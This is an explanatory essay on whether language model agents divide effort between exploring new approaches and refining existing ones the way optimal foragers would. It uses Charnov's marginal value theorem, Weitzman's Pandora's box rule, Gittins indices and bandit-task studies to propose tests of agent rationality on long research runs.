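# Do language model agents allocate exploration effort like rational foragers on long tasks?

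## The question and how a long agent run works

A language model agent is a program in which a language model (a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it) works on a task by repeatedly issuing a command and reading the result. By 2026, agents could work for several days without help. On such long tasks, an agent has to divide its limited effort between exploration, which means trying new approaches, and refinement, which means improving an approach it already has. Animals looking for food face a similar problem, and biologists have worked out how an ideal forager would solve it. How much research agents can do on their own depends partly on whether they divide their effort as an ideal forager would.

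In one task from *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, agents had to train an image classifier on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and make it as small as possible while keeping it accurate. The score ranged from 0 to 1 and combined an accuracy requirement with the classifier's compressed size. A typical run took about 45 hours and cost about $310 in model use.

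Suppose the agent has a working design within the first hour, say a narrow network that just meets the accuracy requirement. It can spend the remaining 44 hours thinning the network's layers, storing its numbers at lower precision and adjusting the training schedule, and most of these changes will probably make the network slightly smaller. Or it can build a different kind of network, which might be far smaller or might not work at all.

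Suppose the log shows, two days later, that the agent never built the other kind. The agent may be myopic, meaning that it weighs only the gain it expects from the next step or few steps. Or the software around the model may accept only immediate improvements, which would make any agent look short-sighted. It is also quite possible that the agent was right, since a working design is valuable, many alternatives fail, and two days of thinning layers may have been the best use of the money. The log alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. We also need to know what information the agent had, what its software permitted, and what a good division of effort would have been.

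### Model, scaffold and context

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which some papers call the harness. The scaffold is the software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, provides tools and memory, and applies any rules for keeping or discarding work. Usually, the model's parameters stay fixed throughout a run, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what it receives again as text. For the classifier task, Cai and colleagues used the model GPT-5.5 inside GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial coding tool, and added their own scaffold that restarted the agent whenever it halted.

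A model's context is the text it receives at each step. At the start of a run, the context holds little more than the task and some instructions. Hours later, it also holds the agent's commands, their outputs, and the agent's comments on the results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds for long runs periodically replace the full history with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary might say that one kind of network was not accurate enough but omit that the agent had trained it with a badly chosen learning rate. The approach would then appear to have failed conclusively, even though it deserved a second trial.

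Files survive compaction, so Cai and colleagues describe the state of a run as the context plus the workspace, which is the folder of files the agent has produced. Other researchers have the agent keep a written record. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent searching for prediction models that are accurate and easy to interpret enters the name, basic idea and scores of every attempt in a table. In Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent had to read a research log at the start of each session and, before each experiment, write down its motivation, the exact change and the expected cost. These records matter a lot for how an agent allocates effort, because it can return to a half-finished approach, or avoid repeating a failed one, only if some trace of that approach remains in the context or the files.

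A run's budget may limit time, money, experiments or tokens (the word fragments providers count to measure a model's use). A run can use much of one and little of another. In the classifier task, the budget covered only tokens, but most of the 45 hours went to training jobs that used none. A new approach that takes ten lines of code and six hours of training uses few tokens but a lot of time.

The result of a run is usually its best score so far, the highest that any version has reached. A bad experiment cannot lower that score and only uses up some of the budget, which is one reason a risky attempt may be worth making even when it will probably fail.

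### The autoresearch loop

This kind of work is usually called autoresearch, after a small public code repository that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. In *autoresearch*, an agent works overnight to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The repository has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises.

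1. The agent proposes a change. It might be a different batch size, another optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's parameters during training) or a new architecture.
2. It edits the training file to make that change.
3. It runs the training for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up. That allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.
4. It reads the score, which measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better. The measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so quite different architectures can compete on it.
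5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and the next experiment starts from there. If not, it restores the previous version.

Karpathy's own longer run, as Fortune (2026) reported, went through 700 experiments in two days and turned up 20 changes that sped up training.

Because the third step gives every experiment a fixed five minutes, all experiments on the same machine are comparable. Karpathy also notes that the loop will look for the best model that this machine can train in that time, so an approach that needs twenty minutes to show its advantage will tend to lose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the pattern's success to its score, a single number that either improved or did not, and adds that the time limit reduces the time lost to any one failure. Many research problems have neither a single clear score nor a short limit on each attempt.

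Real runs also need rules for when things go wrong. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reproduces instructions, adapted from Karpathy's, for agents that build medical models. The agent must send the training output to a file so that it does not fill the context. If an experiment overruns its time by more than ten minutes, the agent kills it and counts it as a failure. After a crash, the agent must judge whether the cause is a small mistake worth fixing or a fundamentally flawed idea, and it should give up after a few attempts. The instructions also bear directly on exploration, since they allow a stuck agent to rewind to an earlier version, but only "very very sparingly (if ever)".

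A greedy loop is a scaffold that changes one thing, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise reverts it. If the classifier run used such a loop, the agent might spend a day refining the narrow network and then try a different kind of network for the first time. The loop would discard that rough first version unless its first score beat the refined network's. The agent may well have judged that the new approach needed ten more experiments, but a strict greedy loop can't take that judgement into account.

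Other scaffolds give the agent more freedom or run slower experiments. In the runs of Cai and colleagues, which they also call autoresearch, the agent edits, tests and submits as often as it chooses before it halts, and the run's score is that of its best submission. Safdar and Saadeldin kept the greedy rule but applied it to experiments with a median length of two and a half hours, running about 150 jobs over ten weeks. A failed experiment takes five minutes in Karpathy's setting but often hours in theirs, so the same willingness to take risks could be sensible in his setting and wasteful in theirs.

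*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) observes that scaffolds built for research can make agents more reliable, but also make it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the agent's ability. Faults are hard to attribute for the same reason. If a run never leaves its first approach, the cause may be the model, the keep-or-revert rule, or a sentence in the instructions.

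### From food patches to approaches

The comparison with foraging is much older than language models. Food in nature often comes in clumps, such as berries on a bush. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020) describes how an animal enters a patch, harvests what is there, and then leaves to search for another. As the animal eats, the patch usually empties and each further mouthful takes longer to find. Leaving too early wastes time on travel, while leaving too late wastes time searching a depleted patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the long-run average across the whole environment, a result known as the marginal value theorem.

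Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, applied the idea to people searching for information. In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), they studied a program that sorted a very large document collection into groups and showed the user a few typical words and titles from each. They treated each group as a patch. The user scanned titles inside it, collected the relevant ones, and had to judge when another group would yield more. If the program listed the most relevant titles first, the yield would fall as the user read down the list, as it does for an animal foraging in a bush.

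The user had to choose a group before reading it. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, used the term information scent for the cues that guided this choice. The program often had to summarize 100,000 documents in four lines of text, and the user followed those few words much as a predator follows a trail. Scent in this sense is any readily available cue to the value of something that would take a lot of effort to examine in full. The fuller theory in Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, has separate models for time spent in patches, for scent, and for diet, meaning which items are worth pursuing.

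These terms carry over to a research run fairly directly.

| Foraging term | Person searching documents | Agent in a research run |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A group of related documents | An approach: a family of solutions that share one main idea |
| Food | Relevant documents | Improvement in the best score so far |
| Depletion | Fewer relevant titles further down the list | Smaller gains from each further adjustment |
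| Travel cost | Time to reach another group | Budget spent before a new approach works well enough to compare |
| Scent | Typical words and titles | Published results, what the model has learned in training, short trials, early training curves |

Travel time is the easiest entry to underestimate, because an agent can name a new approach in one sentence. The classifier agent that gives up its narrow network must write new code, debug it, and train the result several times before it can use the score to judge the new approach. The best score will probably not move during that time. An observer who watches only the score would think the effort wasted, just as a forager walking between two bushes would seem to be gaining nothing.

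The analogy with foraging is loose in places. A bush has an edge, but it is hard to say exactly where one approach ends and the next begins. Changing the learning rate is clearly refinement and switching to a different family of network is clearly exploration, but adding a new kind of layer to the old network could be either. An animal's total intake matters, while a run is usually scored only on its best result. An agent can also save an approach to disk and find it unchanged later. Kilpatrick and colleagues point out that Charnov's rule assumes the animal already knows the average yield of its environment. An agent one hour into an unfamiliar problem has little idea what the other approaches would yield.

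The theory's optimality models describe what behaviour would work best in a given environment, so one can measure how far real behaviour departs from it. This does not require searchers to behave ideally, and Pirolli and Card were explicit that the models do not presuppose people with perfect information and unlimited powers of calculation. The ideal forager can serve as the same kind of benchmark for agents, provided that it gets no information the agent lacked.

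### Three decisions

An agent that explores too little may be making any of several mistakes. Its first decision in a run is which approach to try, based on scent and the effort a trial would take, and it makes this decision again whenever it considers something new. An approach with poor average prospects can still be worth trying if its best case is very good and the trial takes little effort. The theory of optimal stopping measures this with the reservation value, the guaranteed payoff at which a searcher is indifferent between taking it and spending the effort to try one more option.

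Deciding whether to leave an approach differs from choosing one because the agent now has evidence of how much its last ten adjustments gained and how long they took. It still has to estimate how much an alternative would gain and how long switching would take. The classifier agent could choose its first network well and still stay with it thirty hours too long. It could also drop five networks in turn, each just before its results would have started to improve.

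The last decision is when to end the search and submit the best result so far. If each further hour uses resources that could go elsewhere, the agent should stop once the expected improvement is worth less than those resources. If the budget is already committed and has no other use, there is little reason to stop early. In many scaffolds, the agent doesn't make this decision. The medical instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* forbid stopping before a set number of loops. In *Agentic-imodels*, the scaffold replies "Continue" whenever the agent halts, until the user decides to end the run, typically after 50 to 200 attempts. Such runs provide almost no evidence on whether the agent can judge when to stop.

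The remaining budget also affects the other two decisions. An approach that needs ten hours to become competitive may be a good bet with forty hours left, but it is useless with five. Pirolli and Card modeled search against a deadline, where the best next move depends on the time remaining. The agents that Cai and colleagues studied could not reason this way from their instructions, because no message told them how large the budget was or how much of it they had used.

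## What a rational searcher would do

To judge whether an agent stayed with an approach for too long, we need to know how long it should have stayed. Charnov's marginal value theorem gives an exact answer for a simple kind of search, in which every approach yields less the longer the searcher stays with it and there is always another one to try. Research doesn't always fit these conditions. Optimal stopping theory covers some of the cases the theorem leaves out, including searches where only the best find counts.

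### Leaving an approach that yields less and less

Let g(t) be the total gain from an approach after t hours of work on it. Let s be the set-up time, the travel cost in hours before a new approach yields anything. A searcher who spends t hours on every approach gains g(t) in each cycle of s + t hours, so the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

The best t is the one that makes R(t) as large as possible, and *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) finds it by differentiation. The derivative of R(t) has the same sign as g′(t)(s + t) − g(t), where g′(t) is the current gain per hour. While that expression is positive, staying longer raises the average. Once it is negative, staying longer lowers the average. The best leaving time t* is the point where it equals zero:

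g′(t*) = g(t*) / (s + t*)

This is Charnov's rule, with set-up time counted in the average gain per hour. We can also find t* graphically by plotting g(t) and drawing a line from the point s hours to the left of zero on the time axis so that it just touches the curve. The line touches at t*, and its slope is the best long-run rate available. The method needs a curve that bends downwards, because a searcher would never have a reason to leave an approach that kept producing gains at a constant rate.

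For example, an approach might yield g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/2)) points after t hours. The rate starts at 5 points an hour and halves about every 1.4 hours, and the total can never exceed 10. With this curve, the equation for t* simplifies to e^(t/2) = 1 + (s + t)/2, which is easy to solve numerically.

| Set-up time | Best stay | Gain from each approach | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.7 hours | 5.8 points | 2.1 points per hour |
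| 4 hours | 3.0 hours | 7.8 points | 1.1 points per hour |

In both cases the searcher leaves while there are still points to collect. *MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) interprets the long-run rate as the opportunity cost of time, so each further hour on an approach has to gain at least as many points as an average hour overall. When set-up takes four hours instead of one, an average hour gains only about half as many points, so it makes sense to stay until progress is much slower.

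Leaving too early lowers the long-run rate more than leaving too late by the same amount. With a set-up time of four hours, leaving two hours too early cuts the rate by 29%, while leaving two hours too late cuts it by only 8%. A searcher who is unsure of t* should therefore lean towards staying.

The 10 in the formula for g(t) dropped out of the equation, so the best stays would still be 1.7 and 3.0 hours if every approach could yield 1,000 points instead of 10 on a curve of the same shape. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) proved that, when all patches are alike, multiplying the gains by a constant leaves the best stay unchanged for any gain curve.

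When approaches differ, the searcher should leave one when its current rate falls to the average rate over all of them. For the curve above, the current rate is 5e^(−t/2). If the average is 2.1 points an hour, the searcher should leave after 1.7 hours, as before. If the other approaches are better and the average is 3, it should leave after one hour. If the average is 5 or more, it should skip the approach, even though the approach would yield some points.

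The theorem describes the result of good searching without specifying how to achieve it, and Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, stresses that its equation is not itself a leaving rule. A bird that flies off after half a minute without a catch may satisfy the equation without measuring any rates. An agent likewise doesn't need to calculate a derivative, or mention foraging in its comments, to divide its time well. Stephens also distinguishes leaving a good patch that is running out, which is Charnov's case, from leaving a patch that experience has shown was poor from the start. Ten failed adjustments in a row could occur in either case, but the agent has a good result to go back to only in the first.

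### Where research differs from foraging

Scoring a run only on its best result can change which strategy is better. Suppose a searcher has ten hours, a set-up time of one hour, and an unlimited supply of approaches that all follow the curve above. A searcher who moves on every 1.7 hours collects about 21 points in total. If only the best approach counts, that searcher scores 5.8, while one who never leaves the first approach scores 9.9.

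So when approaches are all alike and only the best one counts, switching is worthless. Exploration helps in research because approaches differ in how good they can become and the searcher doesn't know in advance which is best. The theorem leaves out this uncertainty. Stephens lists a completely informed forager among the patch model's assumptions, meaning one that recognizes each type of patch on arrival and learns nothing useful while feeding there.

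Kilpatrick and colleagues worked out what an ideal forager would do with less information. When it is very unsure how much food a patch holds, it stays longer in poor patches and leaves rich ones earlier than a forager that knows. It cannot do better, because it has to spend time in a patch to learn how rich it is. So an agent that spends eight hours on an approach that turns out to be bad has not necessarily made a mistake. They also considered patches that do not run out, or do so too slowly to matter, where the ideal forager looks for the best patch and then never leaves it. An approach that still improves steadily after thirty hours is close to that case, and an agent would need a strong reason to abandon it.

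Budgets also end, whereas Charnov's forager maximizes its average rate of gain over an unlimited future. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) studied foraging under time limits with a video game in which people steered an astronaut around four areas and opened boxes of coins. A rich area held five boxes with 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins, always in that order, and a poor one held boxes with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Players had either 25 or 50 seconds. Reaching another box in the same area took 3.4 seconds on average, and reaching one in a new area took 6.1 seconds.

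Because players had little time, Simonelli and colleagues could not use the theorem to find the best strategy. They instead had a computer search a tree of possible decisions, tracking the time, the astronaut's location, and what the player could know about each area. With five seconds left, a player does best to stay even if the nearby boxes are nearly worthless, because there is usually time to open one more but not to reach a new area. Late in a run, staying put may be an agent's best choice for the same reason.

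Charnov's forager also never returns to an old patch, but an agent with saved work can. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, gave people a few sites that refilled at different speeds, so that they had to revisit them. The average reward rate and what the other specific sites offered together best explained when people left a site. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, similarly criticize Charnov's rule for ignoring the structure of the environment and leaving no room for planning. An agent with three half-finished approaches on disk should compare those three rather than rely on an average over all conceivable approaches, which would be of little use.

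### Why the 37% rule is a poor guide

People often use the secretary problem to reason about when to stop searching. In this problem, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but must accept or reject each one immediately, and only hiring the best candidate counts as success. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then accept the first candidate who is better than all of those rejected. When there are many candidates, this strategy hires the best one about 37% of the time.

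The employer needs this strategy because they cannot go back to a candidate they have rejected. With ten candidates, for example, the employer should reject the first three however good they are. There is a 30% chance that the best of the ten is among those three, and in that case the employer ends up with the tenth candidate. An agent that has tried ten approaches can restore the files of whichever did best, so it has no reason to throw away a good early result in order to gather information.

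The secretary problem also leaves out the effort of each trial, so the 37% is the same whether a trial takes five minutes or five hours. The employer knows nothing about the candidates beforehand, while an agent has read about many of the approaches it might try and can start with the promising ones. The problem also treats every choice except the best as worthless, but an agent's second-best approach is usually worth nearly as much as its best.

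### Pandora's box

A problem that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979 fits research much better. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes a searcher who faces several closed boxes, each holding a reward. The searcher knows the price of opening each box and the odds of what it holds, but not the actual reward. The searcher can open boxes in any order, see what is inside, and stop at any time. The searcher pays for every box opened but keeps the reward from only one of them. As in a research run, only the best find counts and old finds remain available. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of game.

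The solution assigns each box a reservation value, written σ. Let X be the unknown reward and c the price. Then σ is the number that solves

E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c

where E means the average over all possible rewards. The left side is how much the box would be expected to add for a searcher who already had σ in hand. At σ, this gain exactly matches the price, hence the searcher's indifference. Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, then the next highest, and to stop as soon as the best reward in hand is higher than every reservation value that remains.

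Suppose an agent has two approaches. The safe one is certain to score 60, and trying it deducts 2 points. Its reservation value σ solves 60 − σ = 2, so σ = 58. The long shot has a 20% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores nothing, and trying it deducts 5 points. Its reservation value solves 0.2 × (100 − σ) = 5, so σ = 75. According to Weitzman's rule, the agent should try the long shot first, even though trying it alone would net only 15 points on average.

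| Plan | Average result after costs |
|---|---|
| Safe approach only | 58 |
| Safe approach first, then the long shot | 61 |
| Long shot first, then the safe approach if it fails | 61.4 |

If the long shot succeeds, the agent saves the 2 points it would have spent on the safe approach. This happens in a fifth of cases, so the average saving is 0.4 points, which is the difference between the last two plans. If the long shot fails, the agent has lost only 5 points and can still try the safe approach.

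The order matters little here. Most of the benefit, 3 points out of 3.4, comes from trying the long shot at some stage. An agent that begins with the obvious approach has therefore done almost nothing wrong so far, and we should check its log to see whether it ever tries the long shot.

A myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead, would often open boxes in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a searcher who already has 10 in hand and can open two more boxes at a price of 1 each. One box has a 50% chance of holding 14, and the other has a 20% chance of holding 18. Starting with the box that may hold 18 is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with the other. A myopic agent would start with the box that may hold 14, because opening that box alone has an expected improvement of 1 after subtracting the price, against 0.6 for the other. The reservation values,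 13 for the box that may hold 18 and 12 for the other, give the right order without any need to compare whole plans. The myopic agent loses only 0.1 on average in this example, but Scully and Terenin note that the loss can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

One such case, probably common in long runs, is when trying a new approach takes many steps, whereas opening a box takes only one. Say the agent already has the safe 60, and the long shot takes five hours of work, loses 1 point an hour, and produces nothing to score until the last hour. An agent that weighs only the next hour will find a loss of 1 point and no gain, so it never begins and gives up the 3 points that the long shot was worth. The same agent would have made the right choice if it could have completed the whole attempt in one step. Short tests in which every choice gets an immediate result could therefore miss the kind of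 myopia that matters most in research.

Under Weitzman's rule, fairly modest changes in these numbers would make it right to refuse the long shot. If refinement had already brought the safe approach to 80, the long shot would add 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average but cost 5, so the agent should stick with what it has. If the long shot cost 9 instead of 5, its reservation value would drop to 55, and the agent should try the safe approach first and stop there.

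Even when the whole run is already paid for, an hour spent on a new approach gives up roughly what refinement would have gained in that hour, so the marginal value theorem applies again. The agent in the earlier example has a score of 60 and a 20% chance of reaching 100 by other means, an expected improvement of 8 points. If the attempt takes five hours, it becomes worthwhile once refinement gains less than about 1.6 points an hour. Early in the run, refinement may well be faster than that, and the agent should continue refining. Later, refinement slows, and the same attempt becomes worthwhile even though its chance of success and expected improvement haven't changed.

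Real approaches are also less independent than Weitzman's boxes. If a large network fails because there is too little training data, other large networks will probably fail too. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) extended Weitzman's rule to related options in automated searches, such as tuning a classifier's settings on rented computers. Their method uses a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and recalculates every reservation value after each result. The search stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement that covers its cost. Xie and colleagues proved that, on average, a search that chooses its trials with a matching rule and stops this way does no worse than one that stops after its first trial. In their experiments, many other combinations of search and stopping rules did worse than stopping after the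 first trial when trials were expensive.

Weitzman's order is optimal only when combined with his stopping rule. If a scaffold fixes the number of experiments in advance, or prevents the agent from stopping, the option with the highest reservation value may no longer be the best one to try first.

### The value of several probes

An agent often can't tell which of several new approaches is best, but it can give each a short trial, or probe, and continue with the winner. Suppose each approach has a ceiling, the best score it could reach with enough refinement, and that ceilings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. An agent that picks one approach at random can expect a ceiling of 50. The expected best of n approaches is 100 × n/(n + 1), which gives 67 for two, 75 for three and 80 for four. Each extra probe adds less than the last, and it takes nine to reach 90.

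Refinement cannot make up for this difference. An agent that perfects a randomly chosen approach reaches 50 on average, while one that probes four approaches and gets only 80% of the way to the best one's ceiling averages 64.

If each probe deducts 2 points, four probes leave an average of 72. The best fixed number is six, which leaves just under 74. Weitzman's rule does better because the agent decides after each result whether to continue. For these approaches, the reservation value σ solves (100 − σ)²/200 = 2, so σ = 80, and the agent should keep probing until it finds a ceiling above 80. That takes five probes on average, but sometimes one and sometimes fifteen. If there are enough approaches to try, the average result after deductions is 80.

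These figures hold only if a probe reveals an approach's ceiling. Usually it reveals an early score, and an approach that starts slowly may have the highest ceiling. If early scores were unrelated to ceilings, choosing the best of four probes would be no better than choosing at random, and the expected ceiling would again be 50. With real probes, the expected ceiling is somewhere between 50 and 80. Longer probes tend to be more informative but take more effort.

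The approaches must also differ from one another. Four learning rates for the same narrow network share nearly the same ceiling, so trying all four is closer to one draw than to four. If a night of a hundred experiments in Karpathy's loop only adjusts one design, the agent learns almost nothing about the ceilings of other designs, so we should measure exploration by the number of different approaches tried rather than the number of experiments.

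### Approaches that reveal themselves gradually

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its full value at once. The statistician John Gittins found a more general rule for options that reveal their value in stages. The searcher works on one option at a time, and each step may bring a cost, a reward or information, while the other options don't change. The Gittins index of an option is the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and continuing with the option for at least one more step. The best policy is always to work on the option with the highest index. Scully and Terenin summarize the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For an unopened box, the index is Weitzman's reservation value.

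Suppose the long shot's 5 units of effort are split into stages: a quick test that takes 1 and shows whether the idea works, then 4 more to build it if it does. The index σ now solves 0.2 × (96 − σ) = 1, since success is worth 100 minus the remaining 4, so it rises from 75 to 91. The prize and odds are unchanged, but the agent can now drop a bad idea after 1 unit of effort instead of 5. With the safe approach as a fallback, the average result rises from 61.4 to 64.6.

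If the test goes well, the index rises to 96 and the agent should finish that approach. If it goes badly, the approach is worthless and the agent should turn to the safe one. A rational searcher can therefore switch back and forth often, and a log full of approaches begun and quickly dropped does not necessarily mean that the agent gives up too easily.

The quick test is useful because it might change what the agent does next. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the outcome the value of information. If the agent already had a score of 97, the test would have no value, because even a good result would not justify spending 4 more to gain 3 points. The same reasoning applies to many small experiments in a research run, which waste budget if their results cannot change the agent's next decision.

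Gittins's rule is exactly optimal only under strict conditions, and Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem fragile. It fails, for instance, if work on one option changes the others. This is common in research, where a better training schedule found for one network often helps the next. A fixed deadline can also break it. Scully and Terenin still recommend the Gittins index as a principle for designing decision rules, because it performs well in many problems where nobody can calculate the best policy. Small departures from the rule are therefore weak evidence that an agent is exploring irrationally.

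### Can beliefs excuse any behaviour?

We made up the odds in the calculations above. With a score of 60 in hand and 5 points deducted for the attempt, the long shot is worth trying if its chance of success is above 12.5%. Refusing it is rational for an agent that estimates the chance at 10% but not for one that estimates it at 15%, yet the logs of the two refusals could be identical. An observer can always defend a refusal by supposing that the agent's estimate was low. Almost any behaviour is rational under some set of beliefs, so we can rarely test whether an agent is rational from its behaviour alone.

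Biologists had this argument in the late 1970s, when Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of treating every trait of an organism as a product of natural selection. UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* describes the burst of activity that followed in behavioural ecology, especially in research on optimal foraging. Research on overstaying shows that Gould and Lewontin's worry was reasonable. Nonacs's *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001) surveyed 26 studies that compared how long animals stayed in a patch with the exact predictions of Charnov's theorem. In 19 of them, the animals mostly stayed longer than predicted.

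Researchers have proposed several explanations for long stays. Nonacs showed in simulations that they are often best for an animal that must also avoid predators and keep up its energy reserves. Harhen and Bornstein (2023) argued in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* that people stay longer because they are still learning what kind of environment they are in and sensibly give less weight to a future they are unsure of. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* attributes long stays to impatience, since food in the current patch arrives sooner than food in the next. Long stays are rational if danger, hunger or uncertainty explains them, but we cannot tell from the stays alone which explanation is right.

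An experiment with mice illustrates the problem clearly. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*, had mice run between two spouts that gave sugar water at a falling rate. They first used Charnov's theorem, with the true rates and travel times, to predict how long each stay would last. The typical error was 4.90, no better than the 4.88 they got by assuming that each mouse always stayed for its own average time. They then replaced the true rates and travel times with the values that best fitted each mouse's behavior, as if the mouse had mistaken beliefs, and the error fell to 4.10. The mice may have underestimated how fast the sugar water was running out, but adjustable beliefs will improve the fit of almost any theory.

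We may not know what an agent believes about the alternatives, so the best test is to change one thing it can observe, keep the rest the same, and see whether its stays get longer or shorter. Under Charnov's theorem, longer travel between patches should lead to longer stays, and a richer environment should lead to shorter ones. *Attentive monitoring of multiple video streams driven by a Bayesian foraging strategy* (2014) presents both as testable consequences of the theorem, even though real foragers lack the complete knowledge it assumes.

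Calcagno and colleagues proved the prediction about travel for gain curves of any shape, including cases where travel uses energy as well as time. They also showed that the effect of richness depends on which patches improve. The best stay in a patch gets shorter when the other patches improve, but doesn't change when every patch improves by the same factor, just as the 10 dropped out of the earlier example. So if an experimenter doubled all the points and the agent's behavior didn't change, that result wouldn't show whether the agent was rational.

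Both predictions still hold when only the best result counts. Suppose the agent has a score of 60 and a long shot that takes five hours to set up and has a 20% chance of success. It should switch once refinement gains less than about 1.6 points an hour. If set-up takes ten hours, it should wait until refinement has slowed to 0.8 points an hour. If set-up takes five hours but the chance of success is 40%, it should switch earlier, at 3.2 points an hour. The exact figures depend on the agent's beliefs, but a longer set-up would still delay the switch and a higher chance of success would still bring it forward.

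A simple test for the classifier task could give half of the runs working template code for a different kind of network, which might cut the set-up time from five hours to one. If agents with the template leave their first design no earlier than the others, they are not responding to how long switching takes. An agent that was certain the other kind of network would fail would have good reason to ignore the template, so a second test would give half of the runs a report that this kind of network has done well on similar data. If an agent responds to neither change, its behavior is hard to justify under any plausible set of beliefs. The agent must know about the change, and each condition needs many runs because the time agents spend on a design varies a lot from run to run.

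The model predicts the direction of changes in animals' behaviour much better than the exact amounts. Stephens and a colleague tabulated 125 studies of this and a related foraging model, and only 11 gave a clear quantitative fit, though most were not designed to test exact numbers. But animals stayed longer when travel took longer in practically every case where researchers had looked for this tendency. Webb and colleagues found both patterns in the same eight mice. The mice stayed longer when the track between the spouts was four metres instead of one, but they stayed too long overall, especially where the sugar water ran out quickly.

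Testing the direction of a change can still mislead. In Nonacs's simulations, animals with several needs sometimes behaved optimally yet violated even the qualitative predictions about travel. Agents don't face predators, but their instructions may include goals besides the score, such as keeping the code short or avoiding crashes, and these could weaken or reverse the expected change.

Passing is also fairly easy. Stephens concedes that many theories in which animals somehow prefer more food in less time would predict the same trends. An agent could pass by following a crude rule, such as switching whenever a template is available, and still waste most of its budget. Failure on a fair test is therefore more informative than success. To measure how much an agent loses, the experimenter has to control the payoffs and calculate the best strategy. Researchers can do this in artificial worlds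 like those of *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), where the foragers are computer programs that learn by trial and error.

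## Tests where the best strategy is known

In a small artificial task, the experimenter sets all the payoffs and can work out the best strategy, or at least write a simple program that does well. Comparing an agent's score with the score of that strategy or program shows how much the agent lost by dividing its effort badly. We can't do this for the classifier task because nobody knows how small the best possible classifier is. Small tasks are also easy to repeat, so researchers can run them dozens of times to tell whether a poor result comes from the agent's habits or bad luck.

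### Bandit tasks

Many of these tests use multi-armed bandits. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. It should usually pick the option that looks best so far, but it also has to try the others often enough to find out whether they are better.

Suppose there are 50 rounds and two options, one paying out 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent might try each option once and then stay with the one that paid out, choosing at random if they tied. It would settle on the worse option in a quarter of runs and earn, on average, 6.5 fewer payouts than an agent that always picked the better one. If it tried each option five times before settling, it would choose the worse one in only 5% of runs, and the average shortfall would drop to 3.5 payouts.

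*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) was an early study of language models on bandit problems. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find LLMs struggle with exploration*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not explore robustly without substantial outside help. Those models are now several generations old, but newer tests have found similar behavior. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds. A standard bandit algorithm, which gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried, mostly chose the better peer but still checked the other occasionally. The language models settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it.

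*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports too little exploration both when two options each gave a reward 25% of the time and when one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. The first result is weaker evidence of a harmful mistake, since an agent loses nothing by staying with either of two equal options. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed the visible behavior but not the underlying strategy. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that this problem is general and that today's agents only change how they sample from a fixed distribution. A curious agent, it argues, would keep a model of the problem, correct it after each result and use it to choose the next action. By that standard, an agent that proposes a random new architecture after every failure is exploring badly, because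 the failures don't influence its proposals.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports much more favorable results. Most models beat people and came close to the best possible score on several standard tests, including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and have to discover that two of them are better in the long run. The models chose more deterministically than people, much like those in the rigidity study, but they also learned faster from each outcome. A player who commits early to a good deck will do very well on this test, so a high score doesn't rule out premature commitment. Psychologists have also used the task since the 1990s, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it.

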